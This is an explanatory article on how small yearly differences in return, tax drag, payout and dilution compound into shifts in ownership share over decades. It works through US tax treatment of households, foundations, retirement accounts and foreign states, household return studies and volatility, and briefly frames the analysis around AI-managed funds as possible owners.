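# How small tax and return differences shift ownership over decades, and what this means for AI-managed entities

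## How does a small yearly difference change who owns what?

An ownership share is the fraction of all wealth, or of a stated class of assets such as listed stocks, that one owner or group holds. Shares add up to one, so if one owner's wealth grows slightly faster than everyone else's, that owner's share rises each year and the others' combined share falls, even if everybody is getting richer.

Economists have mostly studied this drift in the fortunes of rich families, but the arithmetic is the same for any owner, and many of the largest owners are institutions. Pension funds invest contributions to pay for retirement, and sovereign wealth funds invest for a state, often using oil revenue. Other institutional owners include insurers, university endowments, charitable foundations and family trusts. Financier Worldwide's *Inside the influence of institutional money* puts insurers' assets at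 about 36 trillion US dollars, pension funds' at nearly 30 trillion and sovereign funds' at about 16 trillion.

*Global public markets and corporate ownership*, from the OECD (a policy organisation of mostly rich countries), covers the owners of 46,086 listed companies at the end of 2024. Institutional investors held 47% of the companies' value worldwide and 69% in the United States. Other companies held 9% worldwide. Governments held about a third of the Chinese market and 79% of the Saudi one, and families and small investors accounted for most of what remained.

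Funds, companies, trusts and foundations in which AI makes the main investment or business decisions may become a new kind of owner. Whether the holdings of such an AI-managed entity would grow faster than those of other owners depends on the same few numbers as it does for a pension fund.

### What an owner's growth consists of

An owner's wealth changes each year through its return, its tax drag, its payout and its inflow. The return is what the assets earn, in income and in price rises. Tax drag is the number of percentage points by which taxes lower the owner's yearly growth rate. Payout is the part of its wealth that the owner spends or distributes in the year, and inflow is new money from outside, such as pension contributions, gifts or oil revenue. With everything as a percentage of the owner's wealth,

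growth = return − tax drag − payout + inflow.

*Pareto and Piketty* (Jones, 2014) uses nearly the same accounting for rich households. In its model, a fortune grows at the rate of return minus a wealth tax and the fraction its owner consumes. Inequality depends on how that rate compares with the growth rate of average wealth.

The growth differential is the gap between two owners' growth rates after returns, taxes and spending. It excludes inflow because a fund can double in size on contributions alone while investing worse than everyone else. Such a fund has gained share, but it has no advantage that would last if the contributions stopped.

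In an invented example with ordinary figures, a taxed family and an untaxed foundation both earn 6% a year. The family loses one percentage point to tax and spends 2% of its wealth, so its wealth grows at 3%. The foundation pays no tax but gives away 5%, so its wealth grows at 1%, two points slower than the family's despite the tax advantage.

Earning the market return does not by itself increase an owner's share of the market, because all owners together earn that return. A fund that owns 1% of every listed company will still own 1% next year, however good the year was, if it pays out the same fraction of its wealth as other owners do and takes in new money at the same rate relative to its size. To increase its share, it must differ from other owners in some way, such as by earning an excess return (a return above that of a market benchmark with similar risk), paying less tax, or spending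 less.

An investor can gain a larger share of ownership without any investment skill by spending less than other owners do. The asset manager Eaton Vance gives the example of a stock that rises 8% a year in price and yields 2% in dividends. An investor who puts every dividend back into the stock, with no taxes or trading costs, accumulates 10.16% a year. Shareholders as a group cannot do this with existing shares, since every buyer needs a seller. The investor who reinvests is buying from people who are cashing out, and its stake grows about two percentage points a year faster than that of someone who spends the dividends.

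Some evidence suggests that saving has mattered more than returns in practice. Blanchet (2023), in *Uncovering the Dynamics of the Wealth Distribution*, separated the effects of saving, returns, labour income, inheritance and demography on American wealth since 1962, and found that higher saving at the top was the most important driver of the rise in the top 1%'s share since the 1980s. Theory also supports this. In the model of *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* (2008), investors with wrong beliefs about how fast the economy grows eventually lose out if everyone is equally patient and equally averse to risk. But if those preferences differ even slightly, an investor who is persistently wrong can come to dominate the market.

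### The share formula

Let one owner's wealth grow at a yearly rate $a$ and everyone else's combined wealth at a rate $b$, both compounding continuously and with no inflows. After $t$ years the owner has $e^{at}$ times its starting wealth, and the others have $e^{bt}$ times theirs. Dividing one by the other, the ratio of the owner's wealth to everyone else's has grown by a factor of $e^{(a-b)t}$. If the owner's share is $s$, that ratio is $s/(1-s)$. Writing $d$ for the growth differential $a-b$ gives

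$$\frac{s_t}{1-s_t}=\frac{s_0}{1-s_0}\,e^{dt}.$$

The same rule, written as a rate of change, is $ds/dt = d\,s(1-s)$. While the share is small, $1-s$ is close to one, so the share grows at roughly $d$ a year. This rate falls as the share rises, because there is less left for the owner to gain.

This equation appears wherever types compete by growing at different rates. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* (2026) derives it for two kinds of trading behaviour, using replicator dynamics from evolutionary game theory. In the market model of *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025), prices cancel out of the ratio between two investors' wealth, so the total size of the economy doesn't affect who gains on whom, and a boom that raises everyone's wealth by the same proportion leaves the ratio unchanged.

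Suppose an owner has 1% of all wealth, so the ratio of the owner's wealth to everyone else's is 1 to 99. If the owner's wealth grows two percentage points a year faster than everyone else's, the ratio grows by a factor of $e^{1}$, about 2.72, over 50 years, and the owner's share rises to 2.7%. Owning half of all wealth requires a ratio of 1 to 1, which is 99 times the starting ratio. At two points a year, that takes $\ln 99/0.02$, or about 230 years.

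| Growth differential (points a year) | A 1% share after 50 years | A 1% share after 100 years | Years from 1% to half | Years from 10% to half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3% | 1.6% | 920 | 440 |
| 1 | 1.6% | 2.7% | 460 | 220 |
| 2 | 2.7% | 6.9% | 230 | 110 |
| 5 | 11% | 60% | 92 | 44 |

A small differential takes centuries to shift ownership substantially unless the owner starts out large. An owner that begins with 10% and a two-point differential reaches half in about 110 years, which is longer than most institutions have existed. *Natural Selection in Financial Markets* similarly finds in its calibrations that the market weeds out badly informed investors, but that the process is "excessively slow". No single fund holds close to a tenth of the world's wealth, but a whole class of owners can, so the last column of the table is the relevant one for a class.

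The formula also assumes that the differential lasts, and for families it usually hasn't. In *The Myth of Dynastic Wealth*, Arnott, Bernstein and Wu (2015) studied turnover on the Forbes 400, the magazine's yearly list of the richest Americans, and concluded that heirs typically halve an inherited fortune, relative to GDP per head, every 20 years or less. That is a differential of about minus 3.5 points a year, which they attribute to spending, gifts, taxes, bad investments and the splitting of bequests. The figure needs some caution because families on a rich list tend to be near their peak, so their later decline is partly the end of a lucky run. The paper also repeats a 1997 calculation by two of the three that one dollar, invested at a real 5% since the birth of Christ, would by then have grown into a ball of gold larger than the Earth's orbit around the sun. Since nobody has wealth on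 that scale, no fortune can have compounded at that rate for anything close to that long.

The effect of a small yearly difference depends heavily on how often owners die. In Jones's model, wealth concentration depends on a fortune's growth relative to average wealth, divided by the rate at which births and deaths bring in new owners. When that rate is lower, the same modest growth produces much larger fortunes at the top. Institutions need separate treatment mainly because a foundation or a sovereign fund does not die and has no heirs to divide it.

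A yearly advantage can also shrink as the owner's share grows. *Persistence of Bounded Rationality in Financial Markets* includes a case where a behaviour's advantage falls linearly as the behaviour spreads, so its share stops rising when the advantage reaches zero. Many investment strategies have a capacity limit, an amount of money beyond which they stop earning their excess return. If an investor has a two-point advantage that disappears once it holds 5% of the market, its share will stop growing at 5%, regardless of the share the table gives for a two-point difference.

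Taxes and returns also affect each other. Jones describes a version of the model in which a wealth tax raises the pre-tax return just enough to leave the distribution of wealth unchanged. Even without this effect, a tax that everyone pays at the same rate lowers $a$ and $b$ equally, so a tax changes $d$ only if some owners pay it and others escape it.

### Dilution by new savings

The formula so far covers only wealth that already exists. It leaves out dilution by new savings, which happens because people save from their wages and found companies, adding to total wealth but not to the existing owner's holdings.

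Suppose that each year other people add new wealth equal to a fraction $n$ of all wealth. The total now grows at $sa + (1-s)b + n$. The owner's share grows at the owner's own rate $a$ minus that total, which simplifies to $d(1-s) - n$. So

$$\frac{ds}{dt}=s\,[\,d(1-s)-n\,].$$

If $d$ is larger than $n$, the share settles at $s = 1 - n/d$, where the bracket is zero. If $d$ is less than or equal to $n$, the share shrinks towards zero. A positive growth differential is no longer enough to raise the share, because it has to exceed the rate at which newcomers arrive.

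If $n$ is 2%, an owner with a 1% share and a one-point differential sees that share fall to about 0.6% after 50 years and keep falling. With a three-point differential, the share rises slowly towards a ceiling of one third. It reaches about 1.6% after 50 years and takes some 260 years to reach 10%, compared with about 80 years without dilution. An owner can offset dilution with inflows of its own. While its share is small, new money equal to 2% of its wealth each year cancels an $n$ of 2%, so a pension fund can maintain its share through contributions alone.

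The choice of 2% comes from *Earnings Growth* (Bernstein and Arnott, 2003), which argues that dividends per share grow more slowly than the economy because much of the growth comes from new companies and new shares in old companies. Existing shareholders don't own these unless they buy them. The paper compares the total value of the American stock market with an index of share prices and finds that for every share in existence in 1926 there were, in effect, 5.49 by late 2001, a dilution of 2.3% a year. Figures for 16 countries over the twentieth century also show dividends per share growing more slowly than GDP. The gap was 2.3 points a year in the seven countries that escaped serious wartime destruction and 4.1 points in the other nine, where rebuilding took so much fresh capital. It was 7.5 points in Japan and 0.2 in Sweden.

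This measure of $n$ is imperfect for two reasons. Existing owners buy some of the new shares with their dividends, so not all of the dilution comes from other people's savings. The rate has also changed. *Every Share Counts* (2025), by the index provider MSCI, tracks dilution in MSCI's stock indexes since 2002. Dilution was negative in the United States, Ireland and the Netherlands because companies bought back more shares than they issued. Qatar, Saudi Arabia and China had persistent dilution.

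Despite the American figure, newcomers may still be building wealth there, because an index of listed shares misses every company that stays private. By the OECD's count, the United States lost more listed companies than it gained in 18 of the 20 years from 2005. When listed stocks shrink as a class, an owner's share of them can rise while the owner's share of all wealth stays the same. Anyone quoting a share therefore needs to name the asset class. For all wealth over a long period, 2% is a reasonable illustration, but it should not be treated as a constant.

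### Holder, manager and beneficial owner

An ownership percentage can describe the share of any of three parties. The legal holder is the person or body whose name is on the asset. The manager decides what to buy and sell, and often how to vote the shares. The beneficial owner is whoever ultimately receives the gains.

With a teacher's pension, different parties usually hold, manage and benefit from the shares. The pension fund holds them, perhaps through a custodian bank, an asset management firm runs the portfolio, and the teacher draws the pension. If the scheme promises a fixed pension, the employer may have to cover a shortfall, so it is not entirely clear who the beneficial owner of the last dollar is.

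Mixing up the three leads to double counting. Financier Worldwide puts the asset management industry at well over 125 trillion dollars, but much of that money belongs to the pension funds, insurers and sovereign funds covered in the same article. The 9% of listed shares that other companies hold belongs in turn to those companies' shareholders.

Control of the votes can be separated from holding the shares. The OECD's *Institutional Investor Engagement and Stewardship* discusses "pass-through voting", in which the asset owner directs the votes on shares that its manager holds. This may strengthen large, expert clients, but smaller ones may lack the knowledge to use it. It also breaks up the block of votes that gives a manager influence over a company.

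"AI-managed" describes who manages an entity's assets but leaves open who benefits from them, so a rising share for AI-managed entities need not mean that beneficial ownership has shifted. If millions of households moved their savings into AI-managed funds, those funds could come to hold a tenth of the stock market without any household becoming richer or poorer relative to the others. Control over investment would have shifted substantially, but beneficial ownership would not have changed. Ownership itself could shift if an entity kept its gains and reinvested them, with nobody outside drawing them out.

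### Working back from an observed change

The share formula also runs backwards. Given an owner's share at two dates $t$ years apart, the differential that would explain the change by itself is

$$d=\frac{1}{t}\,\ln\!\left[\frac{s_1\,(1-s_0)}{s_0\,(1-s_1)}\right].$$

This implied differential should be checked against the gaps in tax, return and payout known from other sources. If it is four points a year and the owner's tax advantage accounts for one, the other three must come from something else, and new money is the usual candidate. Dilution has the opposite effect. If other owners added 2% a year in new money, an owner that merely kept a small share steady must have had about two points a year of differential, inflow or both.

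Regional wealth is a good test of the formula because we can check the result against actual growth rates. According to the World Inequality Lab, a research network that keeps a database of global income and wealth, Europe held over a quarter of the world's wealth in 1995 and 16% in 2025. Starting from 25%, the formula gives a differential of about minus 1.9 points a year against the rest of the world. The Lab's growth rates are just above 3% a year for Europe and roughly 4.3% for the whole world, which implies that Europe trailed the rest of the world by about 1.5 points. With these rounded inputs, the two estimates agree to within a few tenths of a point. East Asia's wealth grew by nearly 7% a year, presumably in large part through new saving and building, so the gap is not evidence of a European tax handicap of that size.

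Institutional investors' share has risen faster. *Owners of the World's Listed Companies* (De La Cruz, Medina and Tang, 2019) found that they held 41% of global market value, and the OECD reports 47% for the end of 2024. If the two figures are five to seven years apart, institutional holdings grew about 3.5 to 5 percentage points a year faster than everyone else's. Part of the change may not be real, because the earlier count covered the 10,000 largest companies and the later one over 46,000. Investors who already hold nearly half the market can hardly be out-earning the other half by that much. The likelier explanation is new money flowing in, including from households that sell their own shares and buy a fund instead, which changes the legal holder but not the beneficial owner.

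The same test reveals a different problem in the figures for the very rich. The World Inequality Lab's *Executive Summary* (2026) reports that the richest 0.001% of adults owned almost 4% of the world's wealth in 1995 and over 6% in 2025. This implies that their wealth grew about 1.4 points a year faster than everyone else's. The same summary reports that the wealth of billionaires and centi-millionaires grew at about 8% a year, while the World Inequality Lab's *Global Economic Inequality* gives 2.9% for the top tenth, who own three quarters of all wealth. A five-point gap over 30 years would have raised a 4% share to nearly 16%. The 8% must therefore describe something other than the whole 0.001%, perhaps a narrower group at the very top, or one that more people joined as their fortunes passed a fixed sum.

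Even the 1.4 points describe a wealth rank whose members change over time. Fewer than a tenth of the 400 richest American households were on the Forbes list in both 1983 and 2017. *Displacement and the Rise in Top Wealth Inequality* (Gomez, 2016) divides the growth in this group's share of wealth into two parts. Existing fortunes outgrew the economy by enough to raise the share by 1.9% a year, and newcomers displacing households that had fallen behind raised it by another 2.3%. Luck alone can produce the second effect. If fortunes swing widely from year to year, some households below the cutoff rise above it, and the top 400 gain share even when the average rich household only keeps pace with the economy. *Decomposing the Growth of Top Wealth Shares* (Gomez, 2023) likewise attributes half of the recent rise to entry and exit. Treating the list as a single owner would therefore imply a differential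 of about four points a year, more than twice that of the families already on it.

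## How much is a tax advantage worth per year?

Taxes are the easiest part of a growth differential to calculate in advance, because the law sets the rates. But a large gap in tax rates can produce a much smaller gap in growth. A rich American household faces a top federal rate of 23.8% on its income from shares, while a foundation or sovereign wealth fund pays almost nothing. The household's wealth usually grows only about one percentage point a year more slowly.

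To compare owners, suppose they all hold the same portfolio of American shares, which returns 7% a year, with 1.5 points from dividends and 5.5 from price rises. The 7% is after companies pay corporate income tax, which lowers every shareholder's return equally. The owners spend nothing and reinvest whatever dividends remain after their own taxes.

### A taxed household

Americans pay federal tax of 0%, 15% or 20% on most dividends and on long-term capital gains, which are profits on assets held for more than a year. Under the IRS's *Rev. Proc. 2025-32* (2025), a married couple in 2026 pays nothing on gains until its taxable income passes $98,900, and reaches the 20% rate above $613,700. According to the IRS, couples with incomes over $250,000 also owe a 3.8% net investment income tax, which raises the top rate to 23.8%. The July 2025 tax act left these rates unchanged. Most states also tax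 income, but the figures below exclude state taxes.

The law does not tax the household each year on price rises in shares it has not sold. The Congressional Research Service (2026), which advises Congress, describes taxing gains as they accrue as a proposal. If the government did tax the whole 7% return every year at 23.8%, including those price rises, the tax drag would be 0.238 × 7, or 1.67 percentage points.

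Under current law, the household pays tax each year only on its dividends, which lowers its annual return by 0.238 × 1.5, or 0.36 points. Its wealth grows at 6.64% a year, and $100 becomes $689 after 30 years. A little over $200 of that is the original investment plus reinvested dividends that have already been taxed. If the household then sells everything, it pays $116 in tax on the remaining gain of about $487 and keeps $573. Growing at 5.99% a year with no tax would give the same amount, so the drag is 1.01 points.

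| Tax treatment of a 7% return | Growth after tax | Tax drag (points a year) | $100 after 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax on the whole return every year | 5.33% | 1.67 | $475 |
| Tax on dividends yearly, on gains at sale after 30 years | 5.99% | 1.01 | $573 |
| Tax on dividends yearly, no sale | 6.64% | 0.36 | $689 |
| Full exemption | 7.00% | 0 | $761 |

At the 15% rate, which applies to most couples between the two thresholds, the 30-year drag is only about 0.6 points.

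### Why deferral is worth so much

A yearly tax on the price rises alone would cost 1.31 points. Waiting 30 years to pay it halves the cost, to 0.65 points. The money the household would have paid in the first year stays in the portfolio and earns returns for another 29 years, much like an interest-free loan from the government.

A single tax at the end also can't take more than 23.8% of the portfolio, however fast it has grown. Losing 23.8% once in 30 years equals losing $-\ln(1-0.238)/30$, or about 0.9 points a year, and losing it once in 60 years equals about 0.45. The total drag on the example portfolio, dividends included, therefore falls from 1.40 points a year if the household sells after 10 years to 1.01 after 30 and 0.74 after 60. As the Tax Foundation, a think tank, explains, the effective tax rate falls the longer an investor holds the asset.

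Frequent trading raises the tax drag. An investor who sells within a year of buying pays ordinary income tax rates on the gain, up to 37%, plus the 3.8% net investment income tax. Someone in the top bracket who replaced their whole portfolio every year would have a drag of about 2.6 percentage points, more than twice that of an investor with the same income who bought the same shares and held them.

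Some households never pay tax on their gains. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *Capital Gains Taxation and Deferral* (2022) explains that when an owner dies, the purchase price used to calculate the gain "steps up" to the market value, so the heirs owe nothing on price rises before the death. A family that wants cash before then can borrow against its shares instead of selling them. Its only income tax drag is then the 0.36 points on dividends.

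Ownership statistics count shares at full market value, without deducting the tax the owner would owe on a sale. In the example, they would show the household with $689 until it sold. A taxed household that keeps its shares therefore appears to trail an exempt owner by only 0.36 points a year. The rest of the tax drag appears all at once when the household sells, if it ever does.

Inflation raises the effective tax rate on capital gains because the law does not adjust the purchase price for it, as the Congressional Research Service's *Capital Gains Taxes* notes. If inflation accounts for 2.5 points of the 7% return, the household's drag of 1.01 points comes out of a real return of only about 4.5%. Adjusting the purchase price for inflation would lower the 30-year drag to about 0.8 points.

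This could change soon. *Trump's Team Is Weighing an Investor Tax Break* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that White House officials were due to discuss such an adjustment on 4 December 2026, though there was no written proposal. It cites a congressional estimate that the adjustment would cost $955 billion over ten years if it covered assets people already own, and $165 billion if it covered only new purchases. A 1992 Justice Department opinion concluded that the Treasury can't make the change by regulation, so an attempt to make it without Congress would probably end up in court.

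### Retirement accounts and charities

Rosenthal and Mucciolo (2024) point out in *Who's Left to Tax?* that both main kinds of American retirement account pay no tax on their investment income. In a traditional account, the worker contributes untaxed wages and pays income tax on withdrawals. In a Roth account, the worker pays the tax first and withdraws the money tax-free. If the tax rate is $t$ at both dates and each dollar grows to $R$ dollars, a dollar of wages becomes $R(1-t)$ in either account, so the tax falls on the wages and the drag on the return is zero.

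The two accounts do differ in who owns the balance. The worker will owe tax on a traditional account, so part of the balance shown on its statement in effect belongs to the government.

Congress limits this advantage by capping contributions. In 2024 a worker under 50 could put at most $7,000 into an individual retirement account, and a worker and employer together could put at most $69,000 into a workplace savings plan. Nobody can move an existing fortune into these accounts, so the exemption helps the retirement system as a whole far more than it helps any very rich person.

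Charities can receive gifts of any size. Most pay no tax on investment income. Private foundations pay 1.39% of it, which lowers the example portfolio's annual return by at most 0.1 percentage points. A few universities with very large endowments pay more.

### Foreign investors and foreign states

A French investor who sells Amazon shares in New York generally owes no American tax on the gain. As Rosenthal and Mucciolo explain, US law assigns most capital gains to the country where the seller lives, except gains on American real estate. Dividends from an American company count as American income wherever the shareholder lives, so the US taxes foreign shareholders on them at 30%, which tax treaties often cut to 15% for ordinary shareholdings.

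On the example portfolio, the drag is 0.45 points at the full rate and about 0.2 at the treaty rate. An investor from a country without a treaty loses slightly more to American tax each year than an American billionaire who never sells. Both figures shrink when companies buy back shares instead of paying dividends, because the shareholder then receives the money as a capital gain. The investor's home country may also charge tax, which can easily be larger than the American tax.

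Foreign governments, including most sovereign wealth funds, get better tax treatment because Section 892 of the US tax code exempts them from income tax on American stocks, bonds and other securities. Their tax drag on the example portfolio is zero, including on dividends. *Income of Foreign Governments and of International Organizations* (2025), which contains the IRS's final regulations, keeps two limits on the exemption. It excludes income from commercial activity, which the regulations define more broadly than running a business, and income from a "controlled commercial entity". Such an entity is a company, partnership or trust that engages in commercial activity and in which the foreign government either holds at least half the value or votes, or has effective control.

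A state can therefore own small stakes in every listed American company without paying tax, but it loses the exemption on a company it takes over. The loss is small, because the state would then face the same dividend tax as a private foreign investor. If the company paid the same 1.5% dividend, the tax would reduce the state's return on that holding by at most 0.45 percentage points a year.

Lending is a harder case. Proposed regulations would treat buying debt as commercial activity unless the purchase met certain tests, according to the law firm HSF Kramer (2026). In one of the Treasury's examples, a single loan that a government negotiated itself, to a company in which it owned no shares, counts as commercial. A similar loan counts as an investment if the government owned 80% of the company's shares. Investors objected that standard private lending would fail the tests. The Treasury promised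 revisions, and then in June 2026 the IRS proposed to leave existing holdings under the old rules.

In 2025 Congress nearly cut back the exemptions for both groups. Section 899 of the House tax bill would have raised tax rates on investors from some countries by 5 to 20 points and, as the law firm Haynes Boone explains, removed the section 892 exemption for some governments. Granwell, Odintz and Vanderhoef (2025) report that Congress dropped the provision before the president signed the act on 4 July. Its yearly cost on a share portfolio would have been small, though investors feared it. An investor with a 15% treaty rate would have paid at most 35% on dividends, raising the yearly drag on returns from about 0.2 points to 0.5.

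### The estate tax as a yearly rate

Income tax is only part of what a rich family may pay. The federal estate tax takes 40% of what a person leaves above an exclusion, which the IRS (2025) puts at $15 million for deaths in 2026. If a fortune loses 40% once every 30 years, 60% of it remains each time, and the equivalent yearly loss is

$$-\frac{\ln 0.6}{30}\approx 0.017,$$

or 1.7 points a year. This is more than the whole income tax drag on a patient investor. Pension funds, foundations and states never pay it.

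Few families lose the full 40%, partly because of the exclusion. One person's $30 million estate owes tax on half its value, so it loses 20%, or 0.7 points a year. A $100 million estate loses 34%, or 1.4 points a year.

Planning lowers the bill further. A married couple has two exclusions, and anything left to a citizen spouse isn't taxed until the second death. Each parent can also give $19,000 a year to as many people as they like without using any of their exclusion, so a couple with ten descendants can pass on $380,000 a year. Owners of family companies often give their children minority stakes, which appraisers value at a discount because an outsider would pay less for a stake without control. Some trusts keep assets out of the estate tax for several generations. If all this reduces the tax to 10% of the fortune at each death, the yearly cost falls to about 0.35 points.

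Leaving money to charity also avoids the tax, but it doesn't help the family keep its share of ownership. The family gives up the whole bequest to avoid a 40% tax on it, and the wealth moves to an exempt owner.

### Why exempt owners may not keep the whole advantage

So far we have assumed that all owners hold the same portfolio at the same prices. In practice, taxed investors choose assets that suit their tax position, and their choices affect everyone else's returns.

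Municipal bonds, which American states and cities issue, are the standard example. Their interest is free of federal income tax, so people in high tax brackets bid up their prices until they yield less than similar taxable bonds. Suppose a taxable bond yields 5% and a municipal bond of the same risk yields 3.5%. A household paying 40.8% tax on interest would keep only 2.96% from the taxable bond, so it buys the municipal one. It pays no tax, but it earns 1.5 points less than a pension fund, which buys the taxable bond and keeps the full 5%.

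The pension fund's lead over the household is 1.5 points, compared with 2.04 if both had held the taxable bond. A pension fund that bought the municipal bond would have no lead, because it would be paying for a tax benefit it can't use. Shares may have a similar but weaker effect. If taxed investors bid up low-dividend companies, an exempt fund that holds the whole market slightly overpays for them. Taxed investors can also sell shares that have fallen and use the losses to offset other gains, which wouldn't benefit an exempt fund.

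Exempt investors can also compete away their own advantage. In an extreme case, taxed investors set the price of an asset and require 5.33% after a yearly tax of 23.8% on returns, so the asset has to return 7%. If exempt investors who will accept 5.33% then arrive with enough money to set the price, they bid it up until the asset returns only 5.33%. The previous owners make a one-off profit, and the exempt investors earn only what taxed investors used to keep.

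However, a taxed investor who still holds the asset now keeps 4.06%, so exempt investors' lead has narrowed only from 1.67 percentage points to 1.27. Exempt investors have lost all the extra income their tax advantage originally gave them, but only about a quarter of their lead in growth rate. The lead shrinks further if taxed investors move to assets with lighter taxes.

### Realistic differentials

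The table below compares each owner with a top-bracket household that sells after 30 years and owes no estate tax. It assumes that every owner holds the same portfolio, which returns 7% a year. The figures exclude any price adjustment and any payout, and a foundation's payout can easily outweigh its tax saving.

| Owner | Tax drag (points a year) | Differential against the household |
|---|---|---|
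| US investor in the top bracket who sells within a year | 2.6 | −1.6 |
| US family that holds until death and pays 40% estate tax every 30 years | 2.1 | −1.1 |
| US household in the top bracket that sells after 30 years | 1.0 | 0 |
| US family that holds until death and pays 10% of its fortune in estate tax | 0.7 | +0.3 |
| US family that holds until death and pays no estate tax | 0.4 | +0.6 |
| Foreign private investor, before tax at home | 0.2 to 0.5 | +0.5 to +0.8 |
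| Charity or private foundation | 0 to 0.1 | +0.9 to +1.0 |
| Retirement account | 0 | +1.0 |
| Foreign state with small stakes | 0 | +1.0 |

An exempt owner's lead over the market as a whole is smaller than its lead over this household, because many other shareholders are exempt too. Rosenthal and Mucciolo find that taxable accounts held only 27% of American corporate stock in 2022. If those accounts lose about one point a year to tax and foreign investors lose a little on dividends, the average loss across all shareholders is roughly a third of a point a year. An exempt fund with only that advantage would go from owning 1% of the market to owning about 1.2% after 50 years.

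## Do some investors keep earning more as they grow?

A patient household that pays tax earns about one percentage point a year less than an untaxed owner. Differences in pre-tax returns could matter much more, but few investors have kept earning much higher returns than others as they grew, and much of the apparent advantage is compensation for taking more risk.

### Household returns in Norway and Sweden

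Some of the best evidence comes from Norway and Sweden, whose wealth taxes left records of what each person owned. *Heterogeneity and Persistence in Returns to Wealth* (Fagereng, Guiso and colleagues, 2020) used the records of every Norwegian taxpayer from 2004 to 2015. It calculated each person's annual return as their income from assets, including price rises on assets they hadn't sold, minus interest on debt, divided by the value of the assets. People at the 90th percentile of net worth earned 18 percentage points a year more than people at the 10th.

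Most of that gap comes from debt. People at the 10th percentile owe more than they own, and their interest payments far exceed their income from assets. For financial wealth alone (deposits, bonds and shares), the gap between the 10th and 90th percentiles was 1.6 points.

Some Norwegians also did better than others year after year. A person's wealth, portfolio and other recorded traits explained about a third of the variation in returns. Adding a constant advantage or disadvantage for each person raised the share explained to half. That advantage could still come from a willingness to take risk, so Fagereng and colleagues looked at bank deposits, which the Norwegian government insures up to about $260,000. Nobody can earn more on an insured deposit by taking more risk, but some people persistently did earn more, and educated people tended to use banks that paid better rates. Finding a better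 savings account is a skill, but it does little for someone with a billion dollars.

Bach, Calvet and Sodini (2020), in *Rich Pickings?*, studied the full balance sheets of Swedish households from 2000 to 2007 and found almost no investment skill. They estimated each household's exposure to shares, property and other sources of risk, then compared its actual return with that of a passive portfolio with the same exposures. Across most of the wealth distribution, richer households earned more, but so did their matching passive portfolios. In every wealth group, the average household's return was within about half a percentage point of its passive portfolio's, and the richest 0.01% earned 0.2 points less than theirs. American foundations showed the same pattern over 28 years, with larger ones earning more because they held more shares.

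The two studies' results differ partly because private companies, which have no market price, make up most of the wealth at the very top. The Norwegian study divides a company's accounting profit by its value for tax purposes, so a low tax value makes the return look high. The Swedish study infers risks and values from similar listed companies. When Fagereng and colleagues tried a valuation based on listed companies, the pattern was much the same, except that returns at the very top were lower. The Swedish result therefore looks more reliable for the largest owners.

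### Newer studies

American households show a gap too. *Wealth Inequality in the US* (Xavier, 2020) uses survey data from 1989 to 2019 and reports an average return of 3.6% a year at the 20th percentile of wealth and 8.3% at the 99th. The gap is much smaller among people who are already well off. *Asset Allocation and Returns in the Portfolios of the Wealthy* (Balloch and Richers, 2023) uses wealth managers' records on about 180,000 American investors from 2016 to 2022. Those with over $100 million earned 4.33% a year, compared with 3.88% for those with less than $3 million.

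Picking better investments seems to explain little of even that half a point. The richest investors earned more on private equity, venture capital and hedge funds, but each of their holdings was also riskier, and their advantage after adjusting for risk came from owning many of them at once. Access may have helped a little, because when rich and less rich investors held the same investment on the same date, the richest group earned 0.8 points more, perhaps because it paid lower fees or timed its purchases better.

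The higher returns of the rich may also be specific to one period. *Scale-Dependent Returns and the Interest Rate* (Hayati, 2025) extended the US survey data back to 1949. The richest tenth earned 1.7 points a year more than everyone else from 1980 to 2022, but 1.4 points less from 1949 to 1980. Over the whole period, their lead averaged only about 0.4 points a year. Hayati attributes the reversal to interest rates. The rich own more shares and private businesses, whose prices fall when real interest rates rise, as they did before 1980, and rise when rates fall. The study applies the same price change to everyone's holdings of a given type of asset, so it can't detect skill in picking individual shares.

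In Norway, higher returns also explain less of the largest fortunes than saving or inheritance. In *Why Are the Wealthiest So Wealthy?*, Hubmer, Halvorsen and colleagues (2026) tracked households there over 26 years and estimated how wealthy the top 0.1% would have become with an ordinary household's returns, saving rate, wages or inheritances. At ages 50 to 54, higher saving accounted for 39% of their lead over middle-wealth households, inheritance for 33% and higher returns for 25%. The calculation assumes that people with lower returns would have saved at the same rate.

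### Why volatility lowers compound growth

A portfolio that gains 30% one year and loses 20% the next has an average return of 5%. But $100 becomes $130 and then $104, so it grows only 2% a year. For moderate swings, the compound growth rate is roughly the average return minus half the variance, where variance is the square of the standard deviation. An investor can therefore earn a higher average return than everyone else and still lose share of total wealth.

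The table shows how large the effect can be among Swedish households. It gives Bach and colleagues' estimates of the return on net wealth, in percentage points a year above the return on short-term government debt.

| Position by net wealth | Expected return | Standard deviation | Expected compound return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40th to 50th percentile | 4.5 | 13.0 | 3.1 |
| 90th to 95th percentile | 5.3 | 11.2 | 4.4 |
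| 99th to 99.5th percentile | 6.6 | 16.6 | 4.7 |
| Top 0.1%, excluding the top 0.01% | 8.2 | 27.6 | 4.0 |
| Top 0.01% | 8.3 | 32.8 | 3.0 |

The richest 0.01% had nearly twice the expected return of a household in the middle, but volatility cancelled the whole advantage. Most of their money was in private companies, often just a few. About two thirds of the variance in the return on their assets was specific to those holdings, so a fund that owned a small piece of every such fortune would have avoided most of that risk. By the same approximation, the fund's compound return would have been about 6 percentage points above the safe rate. This is one way a large, diversified institution can outgrow a rich family without any skill at choosing investments.

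In 1956 John Kelly, a physicist at Bell Labs, worked out how much to stake on a favourable bet so that a fortune grows fastest over many rounds. For an investor choosing between shares and a safe asset, let $\mu$ be the expected return on shares above the safe rate, $\sigma$ their standard deviation, and $f$ the fraction of wealth in shares. Growth above the safe rate is then about

$$g(f)=f\mu-\tfrac12 f^2\sigma^2,$$

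which is highest at $f=\mu/\sigma^2$. If shares return 5 points more than the safe asset with a standard deviation of 20%, the Kelly rule is to hold 125% of one's wealth in shares, borrowing the extra quarter. Wealth then grows about 3.1 points faster than the safe rate. It grows 3 points faster with everything in shares, and 2 points faster with half. At 250% the advantage disappears, and beyond that the investor would do better to hold no shares at all.

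The wealth of an unskilled investor who holds only shares grows about one percentage point a year faster than that of one who keeps half in the safe asset, an advantage worth as much as the tax exemption. This advantage is reliable only over long periods, and many people would reasonably refuse the risk.

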